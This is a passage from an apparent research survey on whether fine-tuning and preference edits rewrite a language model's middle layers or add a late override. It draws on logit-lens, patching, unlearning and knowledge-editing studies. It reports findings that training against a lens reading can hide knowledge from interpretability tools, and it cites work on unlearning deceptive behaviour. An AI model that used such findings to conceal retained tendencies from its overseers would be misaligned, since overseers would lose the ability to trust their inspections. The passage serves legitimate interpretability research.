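The model has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Under the logit lens, the forbidden word's probability stayed near zero up to layer 21. On prompts where the word was very likely, its probability then rose to about 0.93 without the instruction to avoid it. With the instruction, the probability peaked around layer 25 and fell to 0.22 by the final layer when the model obeyed, but kept rising to 0.86 when it disobeyed.

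The last feed-forward block raised the forbidden word's logit by 9.7 when the model obeyed and by 12.4 when it disobeyed. The last attention block lowered it by only about 1 in both cases. Most of the difference between the two cases therefore came from the feed-forward block.

Patching also points to the last few layers. In cases where the model obeyed, the study replaced the vector at the answer position with the one from the prompt without the instruction. Doing this at layer 25 or earlier raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07, because the remaining layers could still read the instruction elsewhere in the prompt and suppress the word. At layer 26, the increase was 0.24. (The increase of 0.38 at layer 27 is less informative, since a patch at the last layer simply replaces the output.)

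So late layers can suppress an answer that was becoming more likely. But "Paris" was the top answer only briefly, if at all, and had not appeared in the middle layers. To find an old preference that followed a similar pattern, a researcher would have to read each of the last layers.

### Wrong first, right later

In the experiments with false examples, the middle layers were more often correct than the output. Deng found the opposite in 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, where the middle layers tended to lean towards the wrong answer before the late layers corrected it. Deng's prompts contained nothing misleading, and the models almost always answered correctly.

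Deng tested whether the late layers made the correction by removing the contributions of the last 15% of layers and checking which answers changed. On negation questions, the overall accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell only from 98% to 95%. But 11% of answers changed in the third of questions with the largest mid-layer dips, and none changed in the third with the smallest. On questions about who did what to whom, 29.3% of answers changed in the third with the largest dips and 3.4% in the third with the smallest.

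Damage to the weights had a similar effect. When Deng compressed the late layers of small Qwen models by replacing their matrices with simpler approximations, the models were three to seven times as likely to change their answers to questions with large dips. But rounding the weights throughout the model caused errors unrelated to the size of the dip. We would expect this if the correct answers to questions with large dips depended on the late layers in particular.

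Even among the questions with the largest dips, about 70% to 90% of answers stayed the same after Deng removed the last 15% of layers. In those cases, the earlier layers had probably already corrected the lean, or at least corrected it enough for the model to choose the right answer.

In Deng's interpretation, models assemble the correct answer gradually. A middle layer might, for instance, represent the words in a sentence without yet fully accounting for the "not". On that view, the wrong answer at layer 16 is an intermediate step in a calculation rather than a belief the model then conceals.

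This matters for an edited preference because we have no correct answer to check the layers against. Suppose the middle layers of an edited model favour the horse and its output favours the kayak. The middle layers may still hold the old preference, or they may hold an unfinished comparison of the two outcomes that would favour the horse at that depth even in a model that had always preferred the kayak. Deng found dips in models that nobody had trained to reverse their answers, so a dip alone is weak evidence of an old preference.

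### From a prompt to a trained preference

In all of these conflicts, the model's weights stay the same. The false label, opinion or forbidden word is in the prompt, where late attention heads can read it. A plain question about a horse and a kayak contains no such cue. A false induction head would have no earlier label to copy, so training would have to build the reversal into the weights. The prompt experiments show that late layers can change which answer ranks highest, which makes a late override of a trained preference plausible, but they don't show that training produces one.

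Training might also use a mechanism the model already has. The edited model might process every preference question as if the user had just stated the citizen assembly's view. If the findings of Chen and colleagues apply, that signal would reach the final position before any answer was visible, and the new option would then rise in the late layers even though the old one had never led. A researcher could test this by finding the heads that carry stated opinions in the original model and disabling them in the edited one. If the edit works through those heads, the old choice should come back.

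## After fine-tuning, do the middle layers still compute the old preference?

No published study appears to have decoded a model layer by layer before and after training that changed its preferences over outcomes, as the citizen-assembly edit did. The most direct evidence comes from Deng, who trained two models to reverse their answers and then looked for the old answers in the middle layers. The "preference" in that experiment is again a margin between a right and a wrong answer. Other evidence comes from models trained to be less toxic, to forget facts or to state false ones.

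### Deng's forced inversion

Deng used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B to reverse their answers, and after 150 steps both did so every time. In Qwen, commit depth rose from 0.52 to 0.64, and the middle layers still leaned towards the old answer, with a dip of 1.13. In Llama, commit depth fell slightly, from 0.44 to 0.41. Deng concludes that fine-tuning left Qwen's old preference intact and added a late patch over it, but rewrote Llama's preference in the middle layers.

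The sizes of the weight updates did not reveal this difference. In both models, about half of the total update was in the later half of the layers, as if training had spread it evenly. But an update's size says little about its effect. If training adds $\Delta W$ to a weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, and the matrix's input is $x$, the direct effect on the margin is roughly

$$(u_A-u_B)\cdot\Delta W\,x$$

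Whether the middle layers still compute the old preference depends on the direction of the weight change, but the norm $\lVert\Delta W\rVert$ measures only its size. Two updates of equal size could therefore have very different effects on the model's answer.

Deng's numbers support a weaker conclusion than "an intact old preference". Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so a commit depth of 0.64 is at about layer 18. On average, then, the new answer took the lead for good about ten layers before the end, earlier than we would expect if only the last few layers reversed the answer. The average could also combine early and late reversals. In Llama, which has 32 layers, the drop from 0.44 to 0.41 is a shift of only about one layer.

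Reversing the final answer also changes what commit depth measures, from the last layer that favours the wrong answer in the original model to the last layer that favours the right answer in the inverted model. The move from 0.52 to 0.64 therefore compares preferences for opposite answers.

The dip has the same problem, because it measures the lean towards whichever answer the model finally rejects. Deng does not report how strongly the original Qwen favoured the right answer in the same layers, so we can't interpret the 1.13. If that original lean peaked at 1.2, nearly all of the old preference survived, but if it peaked at 6, training removed most of it from the middle layers.

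Deng does not say whether the 1.13 dip was measured with the logit lens or a patchscope. It was probably the logit lens, because dips of around 1 are common with that method in Qwen2.5-7B, while the patchscope dips reported elsewhere in the paper are all below 0.5. However, Deng also says that all the paper's comparisons between model families use the patchscope. Deng re-measured other fine-tuned models with the patchscope, but not the inverted ones. Part of the contrast could also be due to chance, since each model had only one training run.

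A full inversion may also make a late override unusually easy to learn. A model that has to reverse every answer can compute its original answer and then swap it. Swapping every answer would not have worked for the edit by Mazeika and colleagues, because the original model already agreed with the citizen assembly on most of the test questions. Their edited model had to reverse some choices and keep others, so even a late override would have needed information about the particular outcomes.

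### Training can enlarge the dip without reversing an answer

Deng also used the patchscope to compare base models with their instruction-tuned versions on the same 278 pairs of contexts. A positive change in the table means the instruction-tuned version leaned further towards the wrong answer in its middle layers.

| Model | Change in dip | t |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.007 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.013 | 1.36 |
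| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.140 | 9.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.138 | 7.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.169 | 5.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.182 | 9.37 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.028 | −2.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.031 | −1.29 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | +0.058 | 3.10 |

The t value is the average change divided by its standard error, and values beyond about ±2 are unlikely to be chance. These t values account for variation between questions but not between training runs. Deng attributes the differences between families to how their developers trained them, but the comparison has one pair of models at each size, so it cannot show which part of the training mattered.

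Every model answered at least 97% of the pairs correctly, so instruction tuning reversed almost none of these answers. The larger dips in the Qwen2.5 models therefore cannot be remnants of a preference that instruction tuning removed. If an edited model has a larger dip than its original, a similar side effect of the edit could be the cause.

A smaller experiment shows this more directly. Deng fine-tuned three base models on 398 questions of the same general type, rewarding only the correct output. In a second version of the training, Deng added a penalty whenever the middle layers favoured the wrong answer. In its simplest form, such an objective is

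$$L=L_{\text{output}}+\lambda\sum_{l}\max(0,-m^{l})$$

Here $m^{l}$ is the logit-lens margin in favour of the right answer, and the sum runs over layers from 30% to 85% of the model's depth. The penalty is zero at any layer where the right answer leads. The table shows the average patchscope dips on held-out questions; a negative value indicates a lean towards the right answer.

| Model | Before training | Output only | With mid-layer penalty |
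|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.129 | 0.360 | 0.043 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.230 | 0.378 | 0.068 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.049 | 0.021 | −0.061 |

Ordinary fine-tuning nearly tripled the dip in Qwen2.5-1.5B while raising accuracy on held-out questions from 96.5% to 100%. Commit depth hardly changed (0.479 before, 0.461 after), so the middle layers favored the wrong answer more strongly but for about as long as before. This could happen if training enlarged all of the model's margins. Fine-tuning with the penalty also reached 100% accuracy, but it lowered commit depth to 0.225.

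The penalty seems to have changed more than just the lens reading. After Deng compressed the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy averaged over three seeds was 94.3% for models trained with the penalty and 87.2% for those trained on output alone. The difference was statistically significant for two of the three seeds. Deng also tried training only the last quarter of the layers, which the next section covers.

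### What alignment training leaves behind

Training can also stop the middle layers from favouring the old option while leaving the components that produced that preference in the weights. Lee, Bai and colleagues (*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, 2024) found this when they used DPO to make GPT2-medium less toxic. They trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, then searched the feed-forward blocks for weight vectors pointing in a similar direction to the probe. When activated, these vectors promote toxic words in the residual stream. Subtracting one of them from the last layer lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

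DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208, but hardly changed the toxic vectors. This means little by itself, because DPO hardly changed any of the model's weights. More informatively, the toxic vectors became less active, because small changes spread over many layers shifted the residual stream just enough to avoid triggering them. In Llama2-7b, the gates in the feed-forward blocks, which can switch off a vector's contribution, produced a similar result. When the researchers reactivated the vectors, the models became toxic again.

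They also applied the logit lens to 295 prompts that had led the original GPT-2 to produce a particular swear word. After DPO, the layers that had promoted the word promoted it far less. These curves alone don't show that the old tendency is gone, even though they look like a mid-layer rewrite. If a preference edit works the same way, the old preference will be missing from the edited model's activations, but a small change to the weights or the input might bring it back.

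Other training methods may affect the middle layers differently from DPO. In the probe comparison by Sinha and colleagues, KTO and GRPO made preferred and rejected replies easier to separate, while PPO and SimPO changed little. ORPO made them harder to separate in the Llama and Qwen models, as DPO did. But ORPO also badly damaged the Llama model, whose average score on a conversation test fell from 6.33 to 2.12, and that damage may explain the lower separability in that model.

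Sinha and colleagues then trained crosscoders, which describe the activations of two models with one shared set of features. They found that DPO mostly rotated features that both models used, while ORPO weakened features related to the preference. As with the old probes, a rotation need not change the preference itself. However, none of these experiments reversed a preference, because the models learned to favour the replies that the probes' labels marked as better.

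Training can also change some of a model's internal representations more than others. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and Cai, 2025) found that the direction separating true from false statements was very similar before and after post-training, while the direction associated with refusing requests differed. *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) used patching to trace the effects of preference training in Llama-3.2-1B to the middle layers.

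Content learned in fine-tuning can be readable in the middle layers even when the model processes unrelated text. In the work on narrow fine-tuning described earlier, one model had learned false baking tips. On ordinary web text, the difference between its middle-layer vectors and the original model's decoded to words like "Cake" and "Culinary". This shows that training added something by the middle layers, but not whether the old facts about baking were still there. The traces largely disappeared when the researchers mixed the training documents with an equal amount of ordinary text.

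### Do unlearned facts stay readable?

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Researchers who study it can train another model that never saw the facts in question and use it as a baseline, which preference studies usually lack.

In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this baseline to examine 398 models that others had trained to forget facts about fictitious authors. They asked questions that pointed to an author without naming them, kept the questions where the model did not produce the name, and used the Jacobian lens to search for the name in the middle-to-late layers. They scaled the results so that 0 matched a model that had never seen the facts and 1 matched the original model. The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models scored above 0.

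The median score was 1.00 for a method that trained models to say "I don't know", but 0.00 for NPO, which treats the unwanted answers as rejected responses. When Song and colleagues retrained the models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others, models with higher scores recovered in fewer steps (rank correlation −0.70). But the readings could not predict which facts would return. So a middle-layer reading might show how fragile a preference edit is overall, but not which individual choices will revert.

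Song and colleagues also trained models to lower the score directly. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned after retraining rose from 28.3% to 38.7%. They conclude that the training hid the knowledge from the lens. Deng's penalty could do the same, because it also trains on a lens reading. The patchscope and compression results make this less likely, but Deng did not test whether the mid-layer dip returned after further training.

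Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, show how a baseline can work at each layer. They copy vectors from the unlearned model into the original and measure how much the log-probability of the forgotten answer falls. They do the same with vectors from a model that never saw the fact, then divide the first fall by the second:

$$\text{erasure at layer }l=\frac{\Delta^{l}_{\text{unlearned}}}{\Delta^{l}_{\text{never trained}}}$$

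They limit the ratio to between 0 and 1. If the log-probability falls by 0.4 with the unlearned model's vector and by 2.0 with the never-trained model's vector, the ratio is 0.2, meaning that most of the knowledge is still usable at that layer. They leave out layers where the never-trained model's vector makes almost no difference, because those layers have little to erase. Deng's dip of 1.13 has no comparable reference. For a preference edit, the closest equivalent would be a model that had always preferred the new option, which is much harder to obtain.

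In tests on models that had or had not seen the facts, this patching score ranked a randomly chosen model with the knowledge above one without it 97.1% of the time. A logit-lens measure scaled against the same baseline did so 92.7% of the time, so the lens was a reasonable substitute. CKA, which measures overall similarity between vectors, did so only 64.8% of the time. That low score is a reason to be careful with *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), which used CKA to compare original and fine-tuned models and found the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers. Large late changes fit a late override, but a mid-layer rewrite could also produce them if its effects grew through later layers.

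Some methods remove knowledge from the middle layers. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports that after several standard unlearning methods, the target knowledge could still be decoded from these layers with about 68% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. A method aimed at these layers reduced the accuracy to about 31.5%.

*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) found the pattern most like a late override. It compared two contrasting sets of prompts in two reasoning models before and after unlearning a deceptive behaviour. At layer 8, the direction separating the two sets hardly changed, with a cosine of 0.88 between the old and new directions in one model and 0.95 in the other. At layer 56, the average position of one set along the original direction moved from +176 to −171 in the first model and from +210 to −126 in the second.

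The direction shows only that the model still distinguished the two kinds of prompt, not that its early layers still favoured deception. To look for the old tendency itself, the study trained a probe to predict which questions the original model would give in on. The probe did little better than chance, so the study concludes that these activations are not enough to determine whether a precursor of the behaviour survived.

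### Edited facts can return

Knowledge editing replaces one fact with another, which resembles replacing one preferred option with another. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that edited models could pass the usual tests almost perfectly and still return to the original fact under adversarial prompts. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) offers an explanation for ROME and MEMIT, which change weights in one or a few layers. It proposes that a model can retrieve a fact by several routes, and that these edits suppress the routes without erasing them.

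Suppression can happen in the middle layers. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) calculated how much each layer contributed to the old and new answers before and after successful edits. In the middle layers, attention and feed-forward blocks together reduced support for the original fact. Attention blocks in the middle and later layers then supplied most of the new support for its replacement. The pattern was similar for ordinary fine-tuning, so it is not specific to methods that target chosen layers. A preference edit that worked this way would show little mid-layer dip, but the old preference might still be recoverable.

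The training data may affect how deeply an edit changes a model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as cakes baking at 450°F instead of 350°F. In one method, they trained the model on 40,000 varied documents written as if the fact were true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The model often used the false fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and usually stuck to it when told that its training had included something false. Using probes, they also found that the model represented many of the implanted facts much like true ones.

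Neither a targeted weight edit nor a persuasive prompt changed the model as deeply. Even the documents worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Slocum and colleagues found that using varied documents was important for getting the new belief to spread to other contexts. By analogy, thousands of A/B questions might change a preference less deeply than varied texts in which the model acts on the new preference and explains it, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

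### The answer may change as training continues

Most of these studies examine a model once, after training. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed models during training in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained small models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in several interchangeable ways, then continued training on text that used only some of these expansions (three of every six in the main experiment).

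The models soon stopped producing the deleted expansions. But when one appeared in the input, they continued to treat it as equivalent to the permitted alternatives. This ability began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

Luo and colleagues explain the gap by how changes in the weights accumulate. While the training signal keeps pushing a weight in the same direction, the weight moves a distance proportional to $\eta t$ after $t$ steps with learning rate $\eta$. Random noise partly cancels itself out and moves the weight only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to travel a given distance is therefore proportional to

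$$\frac{1}{\eta}\ \text{for a steady push},\qquad \frac{1}{\eta^{2}}\ \text{for noise}$$

Tripling the learning rate should make the old behaviour disappear three times sooner and the old representation fade nine times sooner. The experiments matched both predictions. Pulling the weights back towards their original values delayed or prevented the fading of the old representation, while weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero, could speed it up.

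The result also held, on a shorter timescale, for a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. It stopped writing French within 100 steps, but its representations of French began to deteriorate only later. The model recovered French immediately if the researchers put French back into the training data before this deterioration began, but relearned it much less readily afterwards.

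The ability to understand the old material survived in these experiments, but that is different from preferring it. An edited model could likewise retain everything it knew about horses and kayaks but no longer rank the horse higher. Still, the results are a good reason to decode an edited model at several points during training. Deng's inverted models were trained for only 150 steps, and the apparent late patch in Qwen might have disappeared with longer training.

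## What happens when only some of the layers are trained?

Researchers who train a whole model have to work out afterwards which layers hold the change. They can restrict the change to certain layers by freezing the others, which keeps the frozen layers' weights fixed during training. Suppose a researcher freezes the embedding (the table that turns tokens into vectors) and the first 24 of 32 layers, then trains the last eight until the model picks the kayak over the horse. Given the same tokens, the original and edited models have identical vectors up to layer 24, so if the original ranks the horse higher at that layer, the edited model does too.

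This gives the researcher the known late override that a sound study needs, and what a lens should find in it follows from the original model alone. Let $m^{l}$ be the original's margin in favour of the horse and $k$ the last frozen layer. The edited model finally rejects the horse, so any lean towards the horse in the frozen layers counts towards its mid-layer dip:

$$\text{dip}_{\text{edited}}\ \ge\ \max_{l\le k}\, m^{l}_{\text{original}}$$

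Here $l$ runs over the frozen layers within the dip's range. In the earlier worked example, the original model's margin was 2.8 at layer 24, so freezing 24 layers would guarantee a dip of at least 2.8. If the margin had stayed near zero up to that layer, the researcher would know before training anything that this lens could not detect such an override.

Freezing guarantees that the old evaluation is still present, but the trained layers may not use it. Their attention blocks can instead retrieve information from the words "horse" and "kayak" and make a new comparison. A stricter control would train only the last layer's feed-forward block, which processes each position separately and so can use only the information that has already reached the final position.

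The guarantee also applies only below the lowest trained layer. Frozen layers above it keep their weights but receive different inputs, so their outputs can change.

### Keeping the lens fixed

The final normalisation and the unembedding come after the last layer, so someone who trains "the top of the model" may train them too. A logit lens that uses the trained versions can then show a change that is not in the vectors, as in the earlier example of swapped unembeddings. The divergence layer could fall inside the frozen part of the model, where the two models' vectors are identical.

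Which weights change depends on the training method. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured how much reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its outputs, changed the weights of two models. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA, the embedding, unembedding and normalisation weights did not change at all. In a 14-billion-parameter model with every weight trainable, the unembedding's relative change was 0.00046, compared with 0.00106 for the feed-forward blocks, and the normalisation weights barely changed.

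The 0.05% change is measured over the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't rule out a large change to a few tokens. Training on thousands of A/B questions could move the unembedding's vectors for "A" and "B" much further than the rest.

Decoding both models with the original's normalisation and unembedding makes the margins in the frozen layers match, apart from rounding, so a mismatch means there is an error in the code. Some smaller models, however, use a single matrix as both embedding and unembedding. Training that matrix changes the vectors that enter the first layer, so no layer is guaranteed to match.

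### Deng's last-quarter experiment

Deng used LoRA to train only the last quarter of the layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the same 398 questions as the full-depth experiments. The table shows the results on 142 held-out questions.

| | Untrained | Last quarter trained |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.5% | 97.9% |
| Mid-layer dip | 0.487 | 0.504 |
| Commit depth | 0.479 | 0.477 |
| Accuracy after compressing the middle layers | 73.2% | 87.3% |

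Deng concludes that training the top of a model cannot repair its middle layers. Most of this follows from the set-up, because Deng did not train the first 21 of Qwen2.5-1.5B's 28 layers. The dip spans about layers 7 to 25, so 15 of its 19 layers were identical before and after training. A commit depth of 0.48 is at about layer 13, which was also untrained.

The small rise in the average dip, 0.017, could come from the trained layers within the range or from changed answers, since reversing an answer changes which lean the dip measures. The number of correct answers rose from 137 to 139. Over 142 questions, the rise in the dip totals about 2.4, so two reversed answers could explain all of it if each added 1.2.

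The trained and untrained models had the same middle layers, but the trained model tolerated Deng's compression of those layers much better. Freezing does not account for this difference. The trained model's last layers had evidently become better at extracting the right answer from damaged vectors.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the model with only its last quarter trained scored 96.3% after the middle layers were compressed, versus 92.5% for the one trained with a penalty on mid-layer errors. Deng treats this as one exception to the pattern that smaller dips predict better robustness. The result still suggests that robustness is weak evidence for a mid-layer rewrite, because an edit confined to the last layers can also be robust.

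Deng's experiment taught the model correct answers, nearly all of which it already gave, so it is not the known override described above. The missing experiment would train only the last quarter of the layers in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B to reverse the models' answers. It would help interpret Deng's full-depth inversions, which looked like a late patch in Qwen and a rewrite in Llama. If the lens showed little of the old answer even in a Llama model with its first 24 layers frozen, the lens's failure to show a late patch after full-depth training would be very weak evidence against one.

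### Where an edit can be made

Training selected layers shows where an edit can be made, but not where the change would occur if every layer were trained, or which location makes the edit generalise best.

In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions, then applied DPO to only its top layers or only its bottom layers. They used general preference data about the quality of replies. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a judge model compares the replies with those of a reference model. The AlpacaEval figures below are corrected for reply length. MT-Bench conversations are rated out of 10, and the scores in the first and last rows are averages over the two turns.

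| Layers trained with DPO | AlpacaEval 2 wins | Arena-Hard wins | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 3.6% | 6.71 |
| Top 1 | 4.0% | 8.2% | 5.67 |
| Top 3 | 4.1% | 10.4% | 6.32 |
| Bottom 1 | 14.9% | 24.8% | 7.37 |
| Bottom 3 | 16.4% | 25.3% | 7.40 |
| All | 20.2% | 26.2% | 7.47 |

Training the first layer alone produced about 70% of the AlpacaEval gain from training every layer, while training the top three layers produced almost none. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same contrast, with 9.5% for the bottom layer and 3.5% for the top one.

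The architecture may explain part of this. Every later layer can build on a change in the first layer, both at the same position and at later ones. A change in the last layer affects only the scores for the next token, because no layer uses its output. This seriously limits what such a change can do for a whole reply, but matters much less for answering "A" or "B". The last layers might therefore be able to reverse a choice between a horse and a kayak even though they could do little to improve long replies.

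The settings may also have favoured the bottom layers. Zhu and colleagues used one learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, for all four arms that trained only some of the layers. They chose the settings for full training separately, and the best learning rate for this model was ten times lower. Training only the top layer also reduced the MT-Bench score below its starting point, which suggests that the update may have been too aggressive.

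The group's later paper, *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), gives a reason to take this seriously. It reports that full DPO on Qwen2.5-7B scored 25.2% on AlpacaEval at the lower learning rate but only 12.1% at the higher one, a difference about as large as the gap between top and bottom layers in Llama. It repeats the earlier paper's top and bottom figures for Llama-3.1-8B exactly, so it is not a replication.

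Both papers also describe a more extreme edit, in which the researchers inserted a new layer before the first one, initialized it to change nothing, and trained only that layer. Llama-3.1-8B then scored 20.5% on AlpacaEval, about the same as after training all the original layers. The trained layer changed the inputs to every original layer while leaving the original weights as they were.

A preference edit made this way would be a useful second control. The researcher would know that the edit was made in the bottom layers, so if a lens first showed a difference at layer 24, that layer would be where the answer became readable rather than where the edit was made.

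Neither paper tested the middle layers. In *Hierarchical Alignment*, Chen, Dong and Zhang (2026) tested them by applying DPO with LoRA to blocks of neighbouring layers in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each block with three random seeds on 10,000 pairs of replies labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, then measured the DPO loss on held-out pairs.

An untrained model has a DPO loss of $\ln 2\approx 0.693$ because it does not yet differ from its reference. In Qwen, training only the first nine layers reduced the loss to 0.692, while training the best block, layers 13 to 21 (counting from 0), reduced it to 0.675. In Llama, the best block was layers 6 to 16, which reduced the loss to 0.656. Training either of Llama's two deepest blocks left the loss above 0.681, so it fell less than a third as far as with the best block.

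The two groups agree that the top layers of Llama are a poor choice for this kind of training, but they seem to disagree about the bottom layers. They used different data, and Zhu and colleagues trained all the weights in a layer, while Chen and colleagues adapted only the attention blocks. They also measured different things. A lower DPO loss means that a model more clearly separates better replies from worse ones, all written by others, which does not guarantee that the model writes better replies itself.

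### Where unrestricted training puts the change

When all layers are trained, the activations usually change most near the output. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) compared activations before and after fine-tuning at seven depths in 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The change grew towards the output in 189 of 190 ordinary runs. The final layer accounted for 98% of the total change across the seven depths in GPT-2, compared with 41% in BERT-base, a model trained to fill in missing words.

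Later layers are closer to the training objective and tend to receive larger updates, which could explain the pattern. To test this, Billa rescaled every update so that each layer's weights moved by the same proportion:

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta W_l\rVert}{\lVert W_l\rVert}=10^{-3}$$

When the models were trained to predict the next token, the slope of change with depth became steeper in GPT-2 (from 0.51 to 0.61) and disappeared in Pythia-160M (from 0.13 to 0). In the larger Pythia-1.4B, the slope was 0.27 even with equal updates. Update size therefore explains part of the slope in some models but not all.

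Even when all layers receive equal updates, small changes in early layers can accumulate in later ones. Almost every fine-tuned model shows its largest change in the last layers, whether or not it contains a late override, so finding this pattern in an edited model does not show that it has one. Billa's runs did not include instruction tuning or preference training.

Changes to the weights can be distributed across layers differently from changes to the activations. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that the attention weights of OLMo2-13B changed about twice as much in the final layer as in the early ones. But *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changes were spread roughly evenly across the layers of a chat model trained with DPO, with 70% to 90% of the weights unchanged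 in most layers. Updates were also evenly spread in Deng's inverted models. Supervised training may concentrate changes near the output more than DPO does, although no study here compares the two on the same model and data.

The layers that change most during fine-tuning are not necessarily the most important. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) compared many fine-tuned models and found that accuracy gains were most closely related to weight changes at about 60% of the model's depth. This is only a correlation, so removing the changes from one part of a model is a more direct test of whether they matter.

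Chen and colleagues trained models with LoRA adapters at every layer. They then kept the adapters in one third of the layers, switched off the rest, and measured how much of the improvement in DPO loss remained.

| Adapters kept | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 16% | 50% |
| Middle third | 77% | 65% |
| Last third | 29% | 13% |

The percentages add up to more than 100, so the thirds partly duplicate one another's effects. The middle third matters most in both models. The last third contributes more in Qwen than in Llama, which fits the difference Deng describes between the two families. However, this comparison uses only one training run per model, and none of the runs reversed a preference.

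Judged by the quality of the written replies, however, the early layers matter a great deal, as Zhu and colleagues also found. Switching off the first third of Llama's layers lowered the average rating by 0.46 on a five-point scale. Switching off layers 9 to 19, a block that Chen and colleagues had selected for its low loss, lowered it by 0.26.

The location may also depend more on the model than on what it learns. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models on five datasets, then replaced groups of layers with the originals and measured how much performance dropped. Within each model, the layers ranked similarly by this drop across datasets, with average rank correlations from 0.61 to 0.87. The most important layers tended to be those where activations already changed fastest from one layer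 to the next before fine-tuning. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, activations changed fastest between layers 8 and 14.

The datasets covered instructions, maths and factual questions. If preference edits behave similarly, finding one in the middle layers may reveal little about preferences, because the same model might have learned a new maths skill in the same layers. Training a comparison model on an unrelated task would help check this.

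### Where an edit generalises best

Zhao and colleagues found that the layers whose weights changed most were not the best ones to train. They divided the layers of OLMo2 models into five segments and trained LoRA adapters in selected segments, keeping the number of trainable weights nearly constant. On grade-school maths problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% when they trained only the second segment from the input, compared with 28% when they trained all the layers. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 13.5% when they trained only the last segment, compared with 19% for all layers.

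The middle layers' advantage was only about three percentage points in the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models. The largest model's best score, 32%, was also lower than the 7-billion-parameter model's, so something other than the choice of layers probably limited the results. When the 13-billion-parameter model was divided into ten segments and tested on recognising toxic text, the main finding was the last segment's poor accuracy of 38.2%, compared with 45.0% for the first segment and 47.7% for the fifth.

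The best layers for preference training depend on how the results are measured. Chen and colleagues compared adapters in the middle third of the layers with adapters spread over all layers, using the same number of trainable weights. The middle adapters had a lower held-out loss in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. But two judge models preferred Llama's replies when the adapters were spread over all layers. In Qwen2.5-14B, a judge rated the replies from the middle adapters 0.09 points higher on a five-point scale.

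None of these studies tested whether a changed preference over outcomes carries over to new situations. A direct test would take several copies of the same model and train a different block of layers in each to choose the kayak, until all the copies agreed equally often with the target on held-out A/B questions. Without this matching, a block that had learned less would appear to generalise worse. The researcher would then ask about new outcomes, reword the question and let the models answer at length. If the copy with only its last layers trained went back to choosing the horse in free-form answers while the others kept choosing the kayak, that would be good evidence that late edits are shallower.

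## Does a difference that appears late come from the late layers?

Late layers that training never touched can still behave differently if their input has changed. Suppose training altered only layer 10, which now adds a new vector $\delta$ to the residual stream. Ignoring the final normalisation, that vector changes the logit lens's margin by

$$\delta\cdot(u_A-u_B)$$

which is zero if $\delta$ is perpendicular to $u_A-u_B$. The lens would then show no difference at layer 10. If layer 26, with its original weights, responds to $\delta$ by favouring the other answer, the difference first becomes visible there, sixteen layers after the one that training changed.

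Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found early changes that behave somewhat like this. The study used six models and twelve simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. For each task, Nadaf took the average vector from prompts with worked examples, subtracted the average from prompts without them, and added the result to the residual stream of a new prompt. Adding the vector worked best at layers 2 to 8, whereas the logit lens typically showed the right answers only at layers 28 to 32. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the added vector produced right answers more than 10% of the time, although the lens did not rank the right answer in its top ten that often at any layer.

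Part of this gap is unsurprising, because Nadaf took those lens readings without the added vector, when the model often wasn't going to give the right answer. The readings taken with the vector added are more relevant. On the tasks where the lens had failed, these readings changed a lot in the Mistral models but hardly at all in the Llama and Gemma models, even though the vector changed the answers just as successfully there. A simplified tuned lens closed only one of 14 such gaps between steering and reading.

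A difference can also become readable many layers before it affects the output. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a model's estimate of its conversation partner's expertise was easiest to decode at layer 8, but adding the corresponding difference in activations there had no effect on the output. Adding it began to have an effect only near layer 36. The divergence layer can therefore be later or earlier than the layer where a change takes effect.

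### The four-cell test

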